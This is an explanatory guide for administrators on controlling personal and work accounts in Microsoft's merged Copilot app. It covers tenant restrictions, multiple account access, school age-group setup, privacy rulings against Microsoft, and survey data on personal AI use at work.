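The proxy works for people in the office or on the firm's remote connection. If Ruth takes her laptop home and connects directly to the internet, her sign-in request bypasses the office proxy, so the firm's header never reaches Microsoft. A cloud-based proxy can solve this, but only if the laptop always uses it.

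#### The Windows device policy

The Windows method is the easiest to try. Daniel sends the tenant ID and policy ID to each laptop, and Windows adds the signal. He can send them through Intune or Group Policy, an older Windows system for managing settings.

Microsoft calls this method a "partial solution". It covers Edge and apps that use Windows' own networking system, but not Chrome, Firefox or apps built on .NET, such as the PowerShell command tool. If Ruth has Chrome, she may be able to open personal Copilot there even though the desktop app blocks her account. Preventing this would take Daniel a lot of extra work. He would have to set up App Control for Business, which limits which programs can run or reach Microsoft's services, and turn on a matching firewall setting.

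The Windows policy may also have no long-term future. Microsoft describes it as a temporary solution, and an undated reply below Bley's post, apparently from someone at Microsoft, says the company doesn't plan to take it out of preview. Its replacement, Global Secure Access, doesn't yet match all its features. For example, the Windows policy can check some requests for files and email after sign-in, which can stop someone from using an access token (a digital pass) that they obtained on another device and copied to a work laptop. According to an August 2026 copy of Microsoft's guide *Set up tenant restrictions v2*, Global Secure Access does this only for Microsoft Graph. This gap matters for preventing deliberate data theft, but much less for stopping Ruth from opening her personal Copilot.

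Microsoft (2025) announced that version 144 of Edge for Business would itself block unauthorised Microsoft 365 tenants, and the feature had launched by late January 2026. The announcement doesn't mention personal accounts, so Daniel shouldn't assume that the feature blocks them.

### What happened in the two tests

Fowler and Asböck both tested the Windows method, Fowler with Group Policy and Asböck with Intune.

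Fowler added the ID for personal accounts to his Entra policy and blocked it. He then opened "Cloud Policy Details" in Group Policy, under "Tenant Restrictions", and entered his tenant ID and policy ID. Personal sign-in stopped working in the Copilot app and in other Microsoft apps. The apps repeatedly asked for his password or showed general errors, and he only sometimes saw a prompt between the sign-in windows.

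He inferred from what he saw on screen that the Copilot app doesn't itself check whether personal accounts are allowed, and that the failure comes from Microsoft's sign-in system. The app's lack of a sign-in policy supports this.

Asböck published his test on Topedia Blog on 2 September. He works with several tenants, so he blocked all outside accounts by default and then allowed the tenants he uses. He added the "Tenant Restrictions" setting to an Intune profile, entered the two IDs and sent the profile to a small pilot group. His results depended on the account:

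- **A work account from a permitted organisation:** the app switched to it normally.
- **A work account from any other organisation:** Asböck saw a message that a tenant restrictions policy didn't allow access.
- **A personal account:** he got a sign-in loop or a general error.

The loop was worse when the app had already saved a personal sign-in, because it kept trying to load that account in the background. So Daniel will probably get the most help-desk calls from people who used personal Copilot before the block.

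These tests are good evidence that the block works on Windows, but they don't show what people see with a proxy or Global Secure Access. Microsoft's tutorial includes a clear "blocked" message for Global Secure Access, but the account in that example belongs to another organisation. Asböck also got a clear message for that kind of account, so the tutorial isn't a good reason to expect one for personal accounts.

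#### Effects on other Microsoft apps

Asböck warns that the policy also affects sign-in to Teams, Word, Excel, PowerPoint, OneNote, both versions of Outlook, and Edge. This includes personal Edge profiles, so the separate "Home" profile that was useful on Ruth's own computer may not work on her work laptop. If she reads her private Outlook.com email on that laptop, she could lose access to it there too.

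Microsoft says the policy doesn't cover personal OneDrive at onedrive.live.com, and suggests blocking that address on a proxy. Without that block, Ruth could lose access to personal Copilot but still upload a client's invoice to her personal OneDrive.

Asböck, a global administrator, found one side effect he couldn't explain. After he turned on the policy, he could no longer open the API permission settings for Azure apps in his other permitted tenants. These settings control what data an app can use. His home tenant was unaffected. Daniel should leave at least one administrator's computer out of the pilot in case something similar happens.

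A short warning to staff would prevent some of the confusion:

> Personal Microsoft accounts no longer work on the firm's laptops. If a sign-in window keeps coming back, you can quit the app from the taskbar and reopen it with your work account. You don't need to change your password.

#### Waiting for changes and finding faults

Asböck's changes to the rules for other organisations normally reached his devices quickly, but changes to the entry for personal accounts took much longer. He advises waiting at least 12 hours. If Daniel allows personal accounts at 5 p.m. and a test fails at 6 p.m., the change may not have reached the device yet, so he should test again after 5 a.m.

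If something still doesn't work, he can restart the "Microsoft Cloud Identity Service" on the laptop. Windows records tenant restriction events in Event Viewer under Applications and Services Logs > Microsoft > Windows > TenantRestrictions > Operational.

Entra's sign-in logs can identify the organisation and app that caused a failure, but only by ID. To find an organisation's name, Asböck pasted its ID into the form for adding an organisation in the cross-tenant settings, and Entra filled in the name.

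#### Reversing the policy

Asböck could remove the restriction from a computer in two steps:

1. Disable the "Tenant Restrictions" setting in the Intune profile.
2. On the computer, open Settings > Accounts > Access work or school, expand the work connection, select "Info" and start a sync.

This removed the settings immediately every time he tried it. In an emergency, it is better than changing the Entra rule to allow personal accounts, which could take 12 hours. Daniel should practise it on one laptop before he extends the block to all 150.

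### An example with two companies

Suppose the building firm buys a joinery company that keeps its own tenant. Ruth now does the books for both companies and has a work account at each. Daniel wants the firm's laptops to accept only these two accounts.

He leaves the default policy on "Block access" for all external users and applications. He adds the joinery company under "Organizational settings", using its domain name or tenant ID. At first, its tenant restrictions show "Inherited from default", which means the block applies to it too. He changes both tabs, "External users and groups" and "External applications", to "Allow access". He doesn't add an entry for personal accounts, so the default blocks them.

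Finally, he sends the firm's tenant ID and policy ID to Ruth's laptop and a few others. Based on Asböck's results, Ruth should see the following:

| Account she chooses in the Copilot app | What happens | Why |
|---|---|---|
| Building firm | It opens | Tenant restrictions apply only to outside accounts |
| Joinery company | It opens | Daniel added an exception |
| Charity | She sees a message that access is blocked | The default blocks other organisations |
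| Personal | She gets a sign-in loop or a general error | The default blocks personal accounts |

If Ruth does the charity's books on her work laptop with the firm's permission, Daniel needs a second exception for the charity. He can limit it to her account there, because Microsoft allows rules for individual users from other organisations, though not for personal accounts.

Daniel could also limit the joinery exception to Copilot. Asböck did this by allowing only two applications:

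- OfficeHome, which includes the Copilot desktop app: 0ec893e0-5785-4de6-99da-4ed124e5296c
- Microsoft 365 App Catalog Services, which includes Copilot Chat: c0ab8ce9-e9a0-42e7-b064-33d422df41f1

Ruth then probably couldn't open the joinery company's email or Teams with that account on the firm's laptop. She needs those for her job, so the wider exception makes more sense for her.

If the joinery company manages its own laptops, Daniel also has to set up a policy in its tenant that allows the building firm. He could also avoid second accounts. Microsoft suggests blocking outside accounts and inviting people as guests, so the joinery company could share files with Ruth's account at the building firm.

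### Macs, phones and unmanaged devices

The Windows policy doesn't cover the firm's 10 Macs. Daniel can cover them with Global Secure Access, which has a Mac client, or with a proxy. Proxies used to conflict with Microsoft's single sign-on tool for Apple devices because firms had to exempt Microsoft's sign-in addresses from decryption. Microsoft says the exemption is no longer necessary on Apple systems released after 2022. Fowler had no Mac to test, and Asböck tested only Windows, so Daniel should test either method on one Mac before relying on it.

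Global Secure Access also has clients for iPhone and Android. Without Global Secure Access or a proxy, personal accounts are harder to block on phones. Intune's app protection policies control what people can do with work data in an app. For example, a policy can stop Ruth from copying a work email into a private messaging app. But these policies generally apply only to the work account, so they don't stop her from signing in to personal Copilot.

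These policies could still prevent the mistake that worries Daniel most. He can test this by copying a sentence from a work chat in the Copilot app, switching to a personal account and trying to paste it. If the paste fails, the policy is protecting the firm's text even with both accounts in one app. Intune can also limit some Microsoft apps on managed phones to the organisation's own accounts. Daniel should check whether the merged app supports this before he buys or installs anything else.

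These controls don't cover Ruth's home computer, which doesn't have the firm's Windows policy or the Global Secure Access client and doesn't send its traffic through the office proxy. Daniel can't stop her from using personal Copilot on it, but he can decide whether she can open her work account there. With Global Secure Access, for instance, he can require people to connect through the firm's service before they open work apps. That would keep Ruth from opening a client's file on an unmanaged computer, though she could still type what she remembers into a personal chat.

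### Whether to block personal accounts

The main reason to block personal accounts is to keep company material out of personal chats, where the firm's protections don't apply. Office Watch points out that having both accounts in one app makes it easier to paste material into the wrong one. A block on the laptop prevents this serious mistake even when Ruth is tired and doesn't check the account, which training can't do reliably.

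The case for blocking personal accounts is strongest for firms that handle medical records, legal files or other material they must keep under their own control. It is also strong for firms that already use Global Secure Access or a suitable proxy, because they can add the block with little extra work or expense.

The main reason to allow personal accounts is that the block affects much more than Copilot. Staff could lose private email and personal browser profiles on their laptops, and the firm would have to deal with sign-in errors that look like technical faults. The block also doesn't cover other companies' chatbots, so if Daniel leaves ChatGPT available, Ruth can paste the same invoice there.

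Some staff may also want to use a personal Copilot subscription on work documents. Microsoft has a separate policy for that, called "Multiple account access to Copilot for work documents". A firm can therefore allow personal accounts on its laptops and still block the use of personal subscriptions on its files.

Daniel may be able to allow personal accounts in general and block them only for the two applications Asböck identified. Microsoft allows rules for particular apps, but Asböck used those applications' IDs to permit work accounts, and neither he nor Fowler tried them as a block on personal ones. OfficeHome includes more than Copilot, so blocking it might also cut Ruth off from other parts of her home subscription. It would be worth trying this on a test laptop, which would take an afternoon plus the 12-hour wait.

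A firm like Daniel's, with no proxy or Global Secure Access, could reasonably allow personal accounts for now, keep work chat easy to reach and teach people to look for the "Work" label. The Windows policy alone would interrupt private email on 150 laptops and still leave Chrome, the Macs and the phones uncovered. If the firm's clients require stricter control, Daniel should plan for Global Secure Access and use the Windows policy only until it is ready.

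## Using a personal Copilot subscription on work documents

Ruth pays for Copilot at home, but the building firm hasn't bought her a Copilot licence. If Daniel allows personal accounts on the firm's laptops, she can add hers to Word and use her home subscription on the firm's documents. Microsoft calls this multiple account access. The firm's rules still apply to the documents because she opens them with her work account and uses her personal account only for the right to use Copilot.

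### How it works in a Word file

Suppose the firm keeps a draft contract for a school extension in SharePoint, and Ruth wants a summary of the payment terms.

1. She opens Word on her laptop, where she has signed in with her work account.
2. She selects her profile at the top of the window, chooses "Add an account" and signs in with her personal account.
3. She opens the contract from SharePoint. Only her work account has permission to do this.
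4. She opens Copilot in the document and asks for the summary.

Employees can use Copilot from a personal Microsoft 365 plan on work documents, as Baroudi (2025) explained to IT departments on Microsoft's behalf in *Employees can bring Copilot from their personal Microsoft 365 plans to work*. The personal account gets no access to the documents, and Copilot can read only what the employee's work account can already open.

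| Question | Account that decides | Result for Ruth |
|---|---|---|
| Can she use Copilot in the document? | Personal | Her home subscription gives her the right |
| Whose usage limits apply? | Personal | Her work requests can use up her home allowance |
| Which files can Copilot read? | Work | Only files she has permission to open |
| Which data terms apply? | Work | The firm's contract, including enterprise data protection |
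| Can Copilot search the web? | Work | Not if Daniel has turned web search off for her |
| Who holds the records? | Work | The firm can audit her prompts and set how long to keep them |

The audit records may not show whether Ruth used a home subscription. Baroudi says the firm can audit everything she does with Copilot on its files, but doesn't say whether the records would identify the subscription. A reader asked below the post how to monitor this kind of use in particular. Daniel could check by trying a home subscription with a test account and looking at the log.

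If Ruth instead copies the payment terms into a personal chat in the Copilot app, the chat runs under her personal account and Microsoft's consumer terms, and the firm has no record of it in its tenant. Microsoft's *How to securely bring your own AI to work* (2026) recommends multiple account access as the safer alternative to such copying, but says this covers Copilot inside the Microsoft 365 apps and "not standalone Copilot Chat".

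Where Ruth keeps the file also matters. Microsoft bases data protection on the account used to open a file, whatever the file is about. If she saved a copy of the contract to her own OneDrive and opened it with her personal account, the firm's protections presumably wouldn't cover what she asked Copilot about that copy.

### What a home subscription can do with work files

Microsoft compares multiple account access with a paid work licence in its guide for administrators:

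| Task | Home subscription | Paid work licence |
|---|---|---|
| Ask about the open document, or have Copilot edit it | Yes | Yes |
| Ask questions that need a web search, if the firm allows it | Yes | Yes |
| Write a draft based on particular documents the user can open | Yes | Yes |
| Ask about documents other than the open one | No | Yes |
| Use the organisation's data through Microsoft Graph | No | Yes |

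Ruth could therefore ask Copilot to write a letter to the school based on last year's quotation, as long as she picked out the quotation herself. She couldn't ask which of the firm's quotations included scaffolding, because Copilot would have to search files she hadn't opened.

Baroudi describes a narrower feature, in which a home subscription works only with the open document. That would rule out the letter. Microsoft's table is probably the better guide, because it was still on the company's help page for home subscribers in September 2026, almost a year after Baroudi's post.

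Only the subscription's owner can use Copilot this way, so someone who shares a relative's Family plan can't. In October 2025, Copilot worked on unsaved Word and PowerPoint files, but Excel files had to be saved to OneDrive or SharePoint first. If only the home account in the app has Copilot, Microsoft counts AI credits, its units of Copilot use, for every open document. A week of summarising contracts could leave Ruth with fewer credits to use on her household budget.

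How much Ruth gains depends on what her work account already includes. She can check by opening the Copilot app with that account and looking at the label under her name. Microsoft's *What Copilot license do I have* explains the three labels:

- **Copilot Chat (Basic):** no Copilot in Word, Excel, PowerPoint or OneNote.
- **M365 Copilot (Basic):** limited Copilot Chat in those apps.
- **M365 Copilot (Premium):** the paid licence, with full Copilot in the apps.

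A home subscription adds the most for people with the first label, and their number probably grew in spring 2026. In March, Directions on Microsoft (2026) reported that Microsoft planned to remove Basic Copilot from those four apps for customers with more than 2,000 seats. At Drexel University, unlicensed users lost Basic Copilot in Word, PowerPoint and Excel on 15 April, and the university told staff who needed it to request a paid licence (*Copilot Chat change in Office Apps*).

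Ruth's firm has only 200 staff, so she probably still has limited chat in Word. Her personal subscription could add tools for rewriting and editing. In its guidance on multiple accounts, Microsoft doesn't explain which allowance Word uses first when the work account has limited chat and the personal account has a subscription.

### Supported apps and excluded organisations

The feature depends on the app and the device. This was Microsoft's list in April 2026:

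| Device | Apps |
|---|---|
| Windows | Word, Excel, PowerPoint, OneNote and the new Outlook |
| Mac | Word, Excel, PowerPoint, OneNote and Outlook |
| iPhone | Word, PowerPoint, OneNote and Outlook |
| iPad | Excel and PowerPoint |
| Android | Word, PowerPoint and Outlook |

Teams and the older version of Outlook for Windows aren't on the list. The web versions of the apps didn't support the feature when Baroudi wrote, and Microsoft hadn't added them by April. If Ruth opens the contract in a browser, she should expect only the Copilot features that come with her work account.

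Microsoft always turns the feature off for US government customers in GCC, GCC High and DoD, and for customers of 21Vianet, the company that runs Microsoft 365 in China. Administrators in GCC can see the setting, but changing it has no effect.

### Turning the feature off

The feature is on unless an administrator turns it off. Daniel can turn it off in Cloud Policy, Microsoft's service for managing settings in its office apps, by setting "Multiple account access to Copilot for work documents" to Disabled. He can apply the policy to everyone or only to certain groups, such as the staff who handle tenders.

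Microsoft has given different descriptions of what Ruth would then see. According to the policy text reproduced in Topedia's *Multiple account access to Copilot for work documents*, the Copilot icon stays on the ribbon but none of its functions work. Baroudi says that Copilot either disappears or shows an error about multiple account access. Daniel should try it on one laptop and tell staff what to expect, so that they don't mistake an unresponsive button for a fault.

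The policy applies only to Copilot licences from outside the firm, so it shouldn't affect the Copilot features Ruth has through work. It also doesn't stop her from signing in to her personal account. If Daniel turned the feature off because he was worried about confidential contracts, Ruth could no longer use her subscription inside the document, where the firm's protections apply, but she could still paste the text into a personal chat without those protections. Tenant restrictions would prevent both uses on a laptop where they work properly, because she couldn't add her personal account to Word.

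### The dispute of October 2025

The feature was months old when the argument about it began. Microsoft announced it to administrators on 16 January 2025, and on 30 January Microsoft (2025) made available a policy that let them block it before it arrived. In February, Microsoft still told home subscribers that they couldn't use their Copilot on an organisation's files. The rollout was due to finish in late March, but by the end of May Microsoft (2025) had moved that date to mid-June, and it later moved it again to early July.

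On 1 October, Microsoft promoted the feature to the public along with its new Premium home plan, and Baroudi's post appeared the same day. Staff had been able to use the feature since the summer, but administrators who had missed the January notice could have first learned of it from this promotion.

Some commenters on the post were angry. One called the feature a backdoor, threatened to drop Microsoft as a supplier, and argued that an IT department should decide which AI tools people use. Others objected mainly to the feature being on by default and wanted Microsoft to leave it off until an organisation chose it. PC Perspective's *Microsoft Enables Shadow IT By Letting People Sneak Their Personal Copilot Into Work* (2025) criticised Microsoft for continually adding Copilot to its products and leaving administrators to find ways to block it.

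Microsoft replied in the comments that administrators remained in control because they could turn the feature off. That answers the complaint about a backdoor fairly well, since the policy had existed for eight months, but it doesn't answer the complaint that the feature was on by default. An administrator who never hears of the feature allows it without deciding to, and a firm that had avoided Copilot because it didn't want AI working on its contracts could find staff using it on them anyway.

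Baroudi mainly argued that people already bring their own AI tools to work, so it is better to give them one that keeps the firm's data under the firm's terms. Microsoft cites its own survey, in which 82 percent of employees used AI tools their employer hadn't approved. Microsoft sells the alternative, though, and the figure doesn't show how many of those people would switch to Copilot. Still, the argument about data is sound if the feature works as Microsoft describes. The journalist Matthew Finnegan quoted Dan Wilson, an analyst at the research firm Gartner, who thought the change shouldn't trouble IT teams much.

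An administrator who had almost immediately disabled the feature raised the separate problem of fairness among staff. Employees who pay for Copilot may work faster, and colleagues who don't may feel pressure to spend their own money to keep up. The administrator also expected difficulties with unions and measuring performance, and wanted employers to provide Copilot equally or not at all. Another commenter added that staff might ask their employer to reimburse them.

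A Personal plan costs about $120 a year in the US. If Ruth pays for one and finishes her monthly report in half the time, her manager may start to expect the same speed from a colleague who doesn't. Microsoft again responded to this objection by saying that administrators could turn the feature off. That would put Ruth and her colleague on equal terms, but only by taking the tool away from Ruth.

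One commenter was more favourable, comparing a home subscription to the headset and mouse he had bought for work because they were better than the standard ones. He thought a colleague's example might persuade a company to buy licences. In the questions and answers with the post, Baroudi says that the feature can help drive adoption and doesn't replace the paid work licence. The critics who saw a sales motive were therefore probably right, although that motive doesn't weaken the data protection.

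### Whether the merger changed anything

There is no sign that the merger changed multiple account access. In its August notice, Microsoft left existing policies in place and didn't mention this feature. On a help page published in September, after the merger began, Microsoft still told home subscribers that they could use Copilot on work files unless an administrator blocked it.

The merger may make the feature harder to understand, though, because Ruth now has the same two accounts in Word and the Copilot app, but they work differently in each. In Word, she can sign in to both accounts and use her home subscription on the firm's contract under the firm's terms. In the Copilot app, her home subscription probably doesn't raise the chat limits on her work account. If she switches to her personal account for higher limits and attaches the contract there, she loses the firm's protections.

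## Setting up the merged app in schools

The merger changed very little for people who use Copilot with a school account. Microsoft changed the app's name and icon but kept the existing controls, as it did for businesses. Campus Technology's *Microsoft Merges Copilot Apps Into a Single User Experience* reported Microsoft's statement that administrators had nothing to prepare.

Two controls that kept chat out of the phone app have stopped working for schools, as they have for businesses. Pupils with free personal accounts can also now chat in the app that the school installed. Doing so previously required a home subscription.

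Suppose Ruth's son Sam, who is 15, goes to a secondary school with 900 pupils, where Priya manages the accounts. Priya has to decide which pupils can use Copilot with their school accounts and what to do about the personal accounts they bring with them.

### Licences and the minimum age

Copilot Chat comes at no extra cost with Microsoft 365 A1, A3 and A5 and with Office 365 A1, A1 Plus, A3 and A5. Microsoft's May 2026 list also includes the student licences that schools receive as a benefit when they license their staff. Agents used in Copilot Chat can cost extra because Microsoft charges for them by use.

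Students must be at least 13. Microsoft first offered Copilot Chat only to staff and to university students aged 18 or over. It planned to include teenagers from the summer of 2025, and *Microsoft 365 Copilot Chat for Students 13+* (jseghersMSFT, 2025) told administrators how to prepare.

A school district can be stricter. New York City and Los Angeles banned student use of AI for a year from the start of the 2026 school year, according to ABC News' *Microsoft commits to sweeping AI privacy rules for students* (2026). New York's ban covers elementary and middle schools, and Los Angeles's extends through high school.

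### Giving pupils access

Before a pupil with a licence can use the app, Priya also has to record what kind of school she works for and which age group the pupil belongs to. The University of Oradea in Romania explains how to set the school type in a guide for administrators, and Microsoft's *Step 9* explains how to set the age group.

1. Sign in to the Microsoft 365 admin center as a global administrator and open Settings > Org Settings > Services.
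2. Under "Microsoft Education Tenant Identifier", choose K-12, the American term for primary and secondary schools, and save.
3. On the same tab, open "Microsoft Education", find "Manage student age groups" and select "Download users".
4. In the downloaded table, fill in the AgeGroup column. Leave the headings exactly as they are.
5. Upload the table, select "Continue", then download it again to check that the values have changed.

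In *Step 9*, Microsoft calls the type of school the "Tenant ID". This is not the long identifier that Daniel copied for tenant restrictions.

| Age group | Usual age | Copilot access at a K-12 school |
|---|---|---|
| Minor | Under 13 | No |
| NotAdult | 13 to 17 | Yes |
| Adult | 18 and over | Yes |
| No value yet | Any | No |

Universities choose "Higher education" in step 2 instead, and Microsoft then treats their students as adults by default.

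The age group is a label, not a date of birth, so Priya has to keep it up to date. Suppose 150 pupils start the school year aged 12. If she updates the table only once a year, a pupil who turns 13 in October waits until the following September for access. If she changes the whole group at the start of the year, all 150 get access before they turn 13. Uploading changes monthly would avoid most of these problems. Schools that use School Data Sync, Microsoft's tool for importing class records, can manage the age groups there.

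Microsoft requires an age group only for student accounts, but doesn't explain in *Step 9* how it tells a student from a teacher. JonKilner, an administrator who commented on jseghersMSFT's post, believed that the K-12 setting blocks accounts with a student licence and allows those with a staff licence. Nobody from Microsoft confirmed this in the comments, but Priya should still check the licence first if a trainee teacher can't open Copilot.

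JonKilner also asked whether a school that wants to keep every pupil out of Copilot now has to set an age group for each one. It doesn't under the rules in *Step 9*, because a K-12 pupil without an age group has no access. A firmer method is to limit Copilot to a staff group in Integrated Apps, which doesn't require recording teenagers as "Minor".

Other commenters reported that a script that also sets the type of school failed with server errors at several schools in 2025. A new version in June fixed the problem for one administrator but not for two others. Using the admin center is now easier. A Swiss school reported that access worked for accounts created in the cloud but not for pupils' accounts copied from the school's own server, and nobody replied with a solution. Priya should test one account of each kind, along with a teacher's and a 12-year-old's, before she announces anything to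 parents.

She can also limit pupils to Study and Learn, a form of chat that encourages them to work through a problem before getting the answer. THE Journal's *Microsoft Highlights AI Safety in New Guide for Schools* (2026) reports that this limit blocks general-purpose Copilot features and applies to Copilot Chat in Edge.

### Sam's school account and his personal account

The minimum age is similar for both accounts, but different people control them.

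| Question | School account | Personal account |
|---|---|---|
| How old must Sam be? | 13, with the right age group | 13, or older in some countries |
| Does parental consent matter? | Microsoft's setup steps don't ask for it, but local law or the school may | It doesn't lower the age limit |
| Which terms apply? | The school's contract with Microsoft | Microsoft's consumer terms |
| Who can review his chats? | Sam and the school's administrators | Sam, and people working for Microsoft in some cases |
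| Who can delete them? | The school decides how long to keep them | Sam |

The age rule for personal accounts comes from Microsoft's current page for young people, which covers the merged app. The information about parental consent comes from an older page on age limits, where Microsoft said they applied "regardless of parental consent or account management". The current page doesn't repeat that sentence, but nothing on it suggests that a parent can now approve a younger child.

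In a personal account, Copilot doesn't use a young person's earlier chats to personalise its answers, and it doesn't show them personalised ads, though Sam could still see generic ones. Microsoft presumably uses the date of birth in the account to apply these protections, so Ruth should check that Sam entered the right one.

For the old consumer app, Microsoft said that it didn't train AI models on young people's data at all. Its promise for the merged app covers users of every age but rules out only the training of foundation models. The old page also described age-appropriate answers about mental health, drugs and adult content. The new page mentions "extra protections" without listing those subjects, but that doesn't show that Microsoft has dropped them.

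### Extra terms for schools in the United States

Stronger terms for protecting student data have been available to American school districts since 1 November 2026. Microsoft negotiated them with the American Federation of Teachers, a large teachers' union. Under these terms, Microsoft can't sell student data or use it for advertising or product development. It also can't train AI on the data, although ABC News notes a narrow exception for data that could help protect students.

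According to *Microsoft's move in the AI school debate* (Gioino, 2026), the standard also bans AI companions for students and requires Microsoft to report a breach within 72 hours. Districts can cancel their contracts and seek damages if Microsoft breaks the rules.

It is less clear whether a district has to do anything to get these rights. Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, said the protections would apply to every district automatically. But Gioino also reports that they become legally enforceable once a district's agreement includes them. A district should therefore add them to its contract. THE Journal says it can do this without renegotiating or buying anything.

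Josh Golin, who runs the online safety group Fairplay, called the safety provisions meaningful but worried that schools would take good privacy terms as a reason to use the product. The standard doesn't settle whether AI belongs in a classroom or at what age.

### A personal account left open on a classroom computer

Suppose a pupil called Leila signs in to Copilot with her personal account at lunchtime and leaves without signing out. In the next lesson, Omar opens the app and asks for help with an essay.

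Omar can see Leila's chats, and his own questions go into her history. If she has connected her email, Copilot could use it in an answer to him. The school's tenant has no record of the chat. Priya's Study and Learn limit doesn't apply, because it covers school accounts.

Omar should stop and tell the teacher. They need to sign Leila's account out completely, because switching to Omar's account could leave hers in the account switcher. Leila can then delete his essay chat from her own phone.

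The best prevention is for each pupil to sign in to Windows with their own school account, because Windows keeps each user's app sign-ins separate. If a class has to share one Windows login, pupils can use Copilot in a private browser window and close it at the end of the lesson. Priya can also block personal accounts on these computers with tenant restrictions. The case for this is stronger than at Daniel's firm, because pupils have less reason to read private email on a classroom computer. She should remove any saved personal accounts first to avoid sign-in loops.

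Schools in the United States should tell pupils not to use the "Import browser data" option on a shared login, because a shared Edge profile might contain several pupils' passwords.

### A 15-year-old with both accounts at home

Sam uses Ruth's home laptop for homework and his own interests. Ruth should give him a separate Windows user so he doesn't open Copilot with her household or work account. He can then keep one browser profile for school and another for home, or check the address in the account switcher before he starts.

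Homework and anything a teacher has shared should go in the school account. The school can search those chats, so Sam may not want to use that account for a question about a friend or his health. His personal account keeps such a question away from the school, but people working for Microsoft may still review it. Microsoft advises young people to leave out their full name, address, school and pictures of themselves, and to talk to an adult they trust about sensitive matters.

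The bigger problem is that Priya's limits don't apply to Sam's personal account. If his school account offers only Study and Learn, he can switch accounts and ask for a finished essay. Priya can't prevent that on a family laptop, so whether he does it depends on Ruth and Sam.

Ruth can use Microsoft Family Safety, or the controls on an Apple or Google device, to block Copilot, limit it to certain hours or turn off features such as image generation. She may have to add Sam to her family group before she can use some of these controls. Microsoft doesn't list a way to read his chats among them.

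A complete block could interfere with his homework, because both accounts now use the same app. Microsoft used to advise blocking copilot.microsoft.com on the home router, but that no longer separates the two accounts, for the same reason that Daniel's firewall can't. Limiting the hours is probably better.

### When a pupil leaves

Sam's school chats belong to the school's tenant and don't move to his personal account when he leaves. When Priya closes his school account, he loses access to them, and the school keeps or deletes them under its own retention policy. Schools have this control under the American standard, THE Journal reports, but the standard doesn't set the same deadline for every school.

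If the school allows it, Sam should copy any chats he needs, such as notes for a long project, before his last day. The export on the privacy dashboard won't help, because it covers personal accounts. If he opened his personal account with his school email address, he should change that address while he can still receive messages there.

Cawley (2026), in *The next chapter is shaped by what education leaders are asking for*, reported in November that Microsoft was ending free email for schools. Copilot stores its memories about school users in their Exchange mailboxes, so Priya should find out what would happen to those memories before she removes mailboxes to save money.

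### What regulators and education bodies have found

Austria's data protection authority has ruled against Microsoft twice over Microsoft 365 Education, the company's office software for schools. Both cases came from complaints that the privacy group noyb filed in June 2024.

In October 2025, the authority found that Microsoft had not given a pupil full access to their data. It also found that Microsoft had told the education ministry too little about how it handled pupils' data, which made it almost impossible for schools to meet their legal duties. According to noyb, it was unclear whether Microsoft had sent data to LinkedIn, OpenAI or the tracking company Xandr. Techzine's *Microsoft 365 Education violates GDPR* reported that the authority also ordered personal data to be deleted because of unlawful tracking cookies.

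In its second decision, in January 2026, the authority found that Microsoft had placed those cookies on a pupil's devices without consent and gave it four weeks to stop. noyb (2026) reported that Microsoft's documents describe the cookies as analysing behaviour and serving advertising. Microsoft argued that its Irish subsidiary was responsible for the product in Europe, but the authority concluded that the American parent company made the relevant decisions. A Microsoft spokesperson told AFP that the company was reviewing the ruling and defended the product's compliance.

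Neither decision was about Copilot, but both matter to Priya because the school and the ministry said they hadn't known about the cookies. A school can follow every setup step and still not know everything the software collects.

In the United States, four students have accused Microsoft of collecting personal data through Microsoft 365 and Minecraft Education. Law360's *Microsoft Says Students' Data-Mining Allegations Fall Short* reports that Microsoft has asked a Washington state court to dismiss the case, arguing partly that the students had no reasonable expectation of privacy. The allegations are unproven, and the products named in the report don't include Copilot.

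Dutch education bodies have studied Copilot. In December 2024, SURF, the Dutch IT cooperative for education and research, advised schools not to use Microsoft 365 Copilot for the time being. The study covered employees and adult students, according to PONT Data&Privacy's *SURF advises against using Microsoft 365 Copilot for now* (2024).

SURF softened its advice in September 2025, after Microsoft had made or promised changes. Privacy Company's new assessment for SURF, *Update DPIA on Microsoft 365 Copilot for education* (2025), found two medium risks and nine low ones, whereas the earlier study had found four high risks. The medium risks were inaccurate personal data in Copilot's answers and Microsoft's retention of some technical records for 18 months. SURF told institutions to use Copilot with restraint, write clear rules for it and block its access to Bing. Even the low ratings depended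 on institutions taking the recommended precautions.

*DPIA for Microsoft 365 Copilot Completed* (Kimmijser, 2026) reports that a further review in May 2026 left that advice unchanged. Kimmijser, who works for Microsoft, answered that users should check Copilot's output themselves and that the technical records don't contain customers' content. Relying on users to check the output leaves much of the work to teachers and students, which is roughly what SURF was worried about.

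These assessments are the most relevant evidence for a school, but they cover the paid licence, which can search a school's documents and email. Sam has only the free Copilot Chat, so the risks of searching internal files mostly don't apply to him, though the risk of inaccurate answers about people does. The assessments also predate the merger, so they don't cover pupils who have a school account and a personal account in the same app.

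## Preventing and handling work material in personal chats

Anyone with two accounts in the Copilot app can put an employer's material into the wrong one. Office Watch warned in September that the merger makes this mistake easier to make, because one app now holds both chats. The counterargument is that the app also includes a protected work chat, which gives people less reason to take a contract to ChatGPT or another outside tool.

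Ruth gains little from that, because she already had Copilot Chat at work in the old Microsoft 365 app. A colleague who opened the consumer app out of habit might gain more, since the protected chat is now one menu away.

There is very little evidence from after August for either view. *Workers are so keen on using AI at work that they're paying* (Woollacott, 2026) reports that in a Deloitte survey of British workers, 63 percent had used generative AI for work, 46 percent said they used free tools at work, and 31 percent used AI without their employer's knowledge. So people still wanted their own tools, but the survey covered AI of every kind and didn't compare workers before and after the merger. It can't show whether the new app has caused or prevented mistakes.

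### How often people use personal accounts for work

The more detailed measurements predate the merger and vary widely, with the highest figures coming from surveys. The research firm Gartner (2026) surveyed 12,004 employees and managers in 40 countries in the first quarter of 2026. Of those whose employers provided AI tools, 88 percent also used personal ones for business tasks.

A 2025 MIT study reported that employees regularly used personal AI tools for work in over 90 percent of companies, while only 40 percent of companies had bought official subscriptions, according to Fortune (2025). The researchers interviewed people from 52 organisations and surveyed 153 senior leaders. The 90 percent is a share of companies, so a company where a few employees do this could count as much as one where everyone does.

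Three security companies measured actual use by monitoring browsers or network traffic. Netskope published its figures for 2025 in its annual threat report. Harmonic Security's *Enterprise AI Provisioned. So Why Is the Work in Personal Accounts?* (2026) covers seven weeks to April 2026. Akamai's *Enterprise AI Usage Risk Report 2026* (2026) uses data from LayerX, a browser security company that Akamai bought. All three sell products to control this kind of use, so they have a commercial interest in finding a lot of it.

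| Source | What it measured | Main result | Result for Copilot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Netskope | AI users at the organisations it monitors | Those using personal AI apps fell from 78% to 47% in a year | No separate figure |
| Harmonic Security | 1,935,247 minutes of AI sessions | 64.5% of activity on personal accounts was work | 80.2% on free Copilot |
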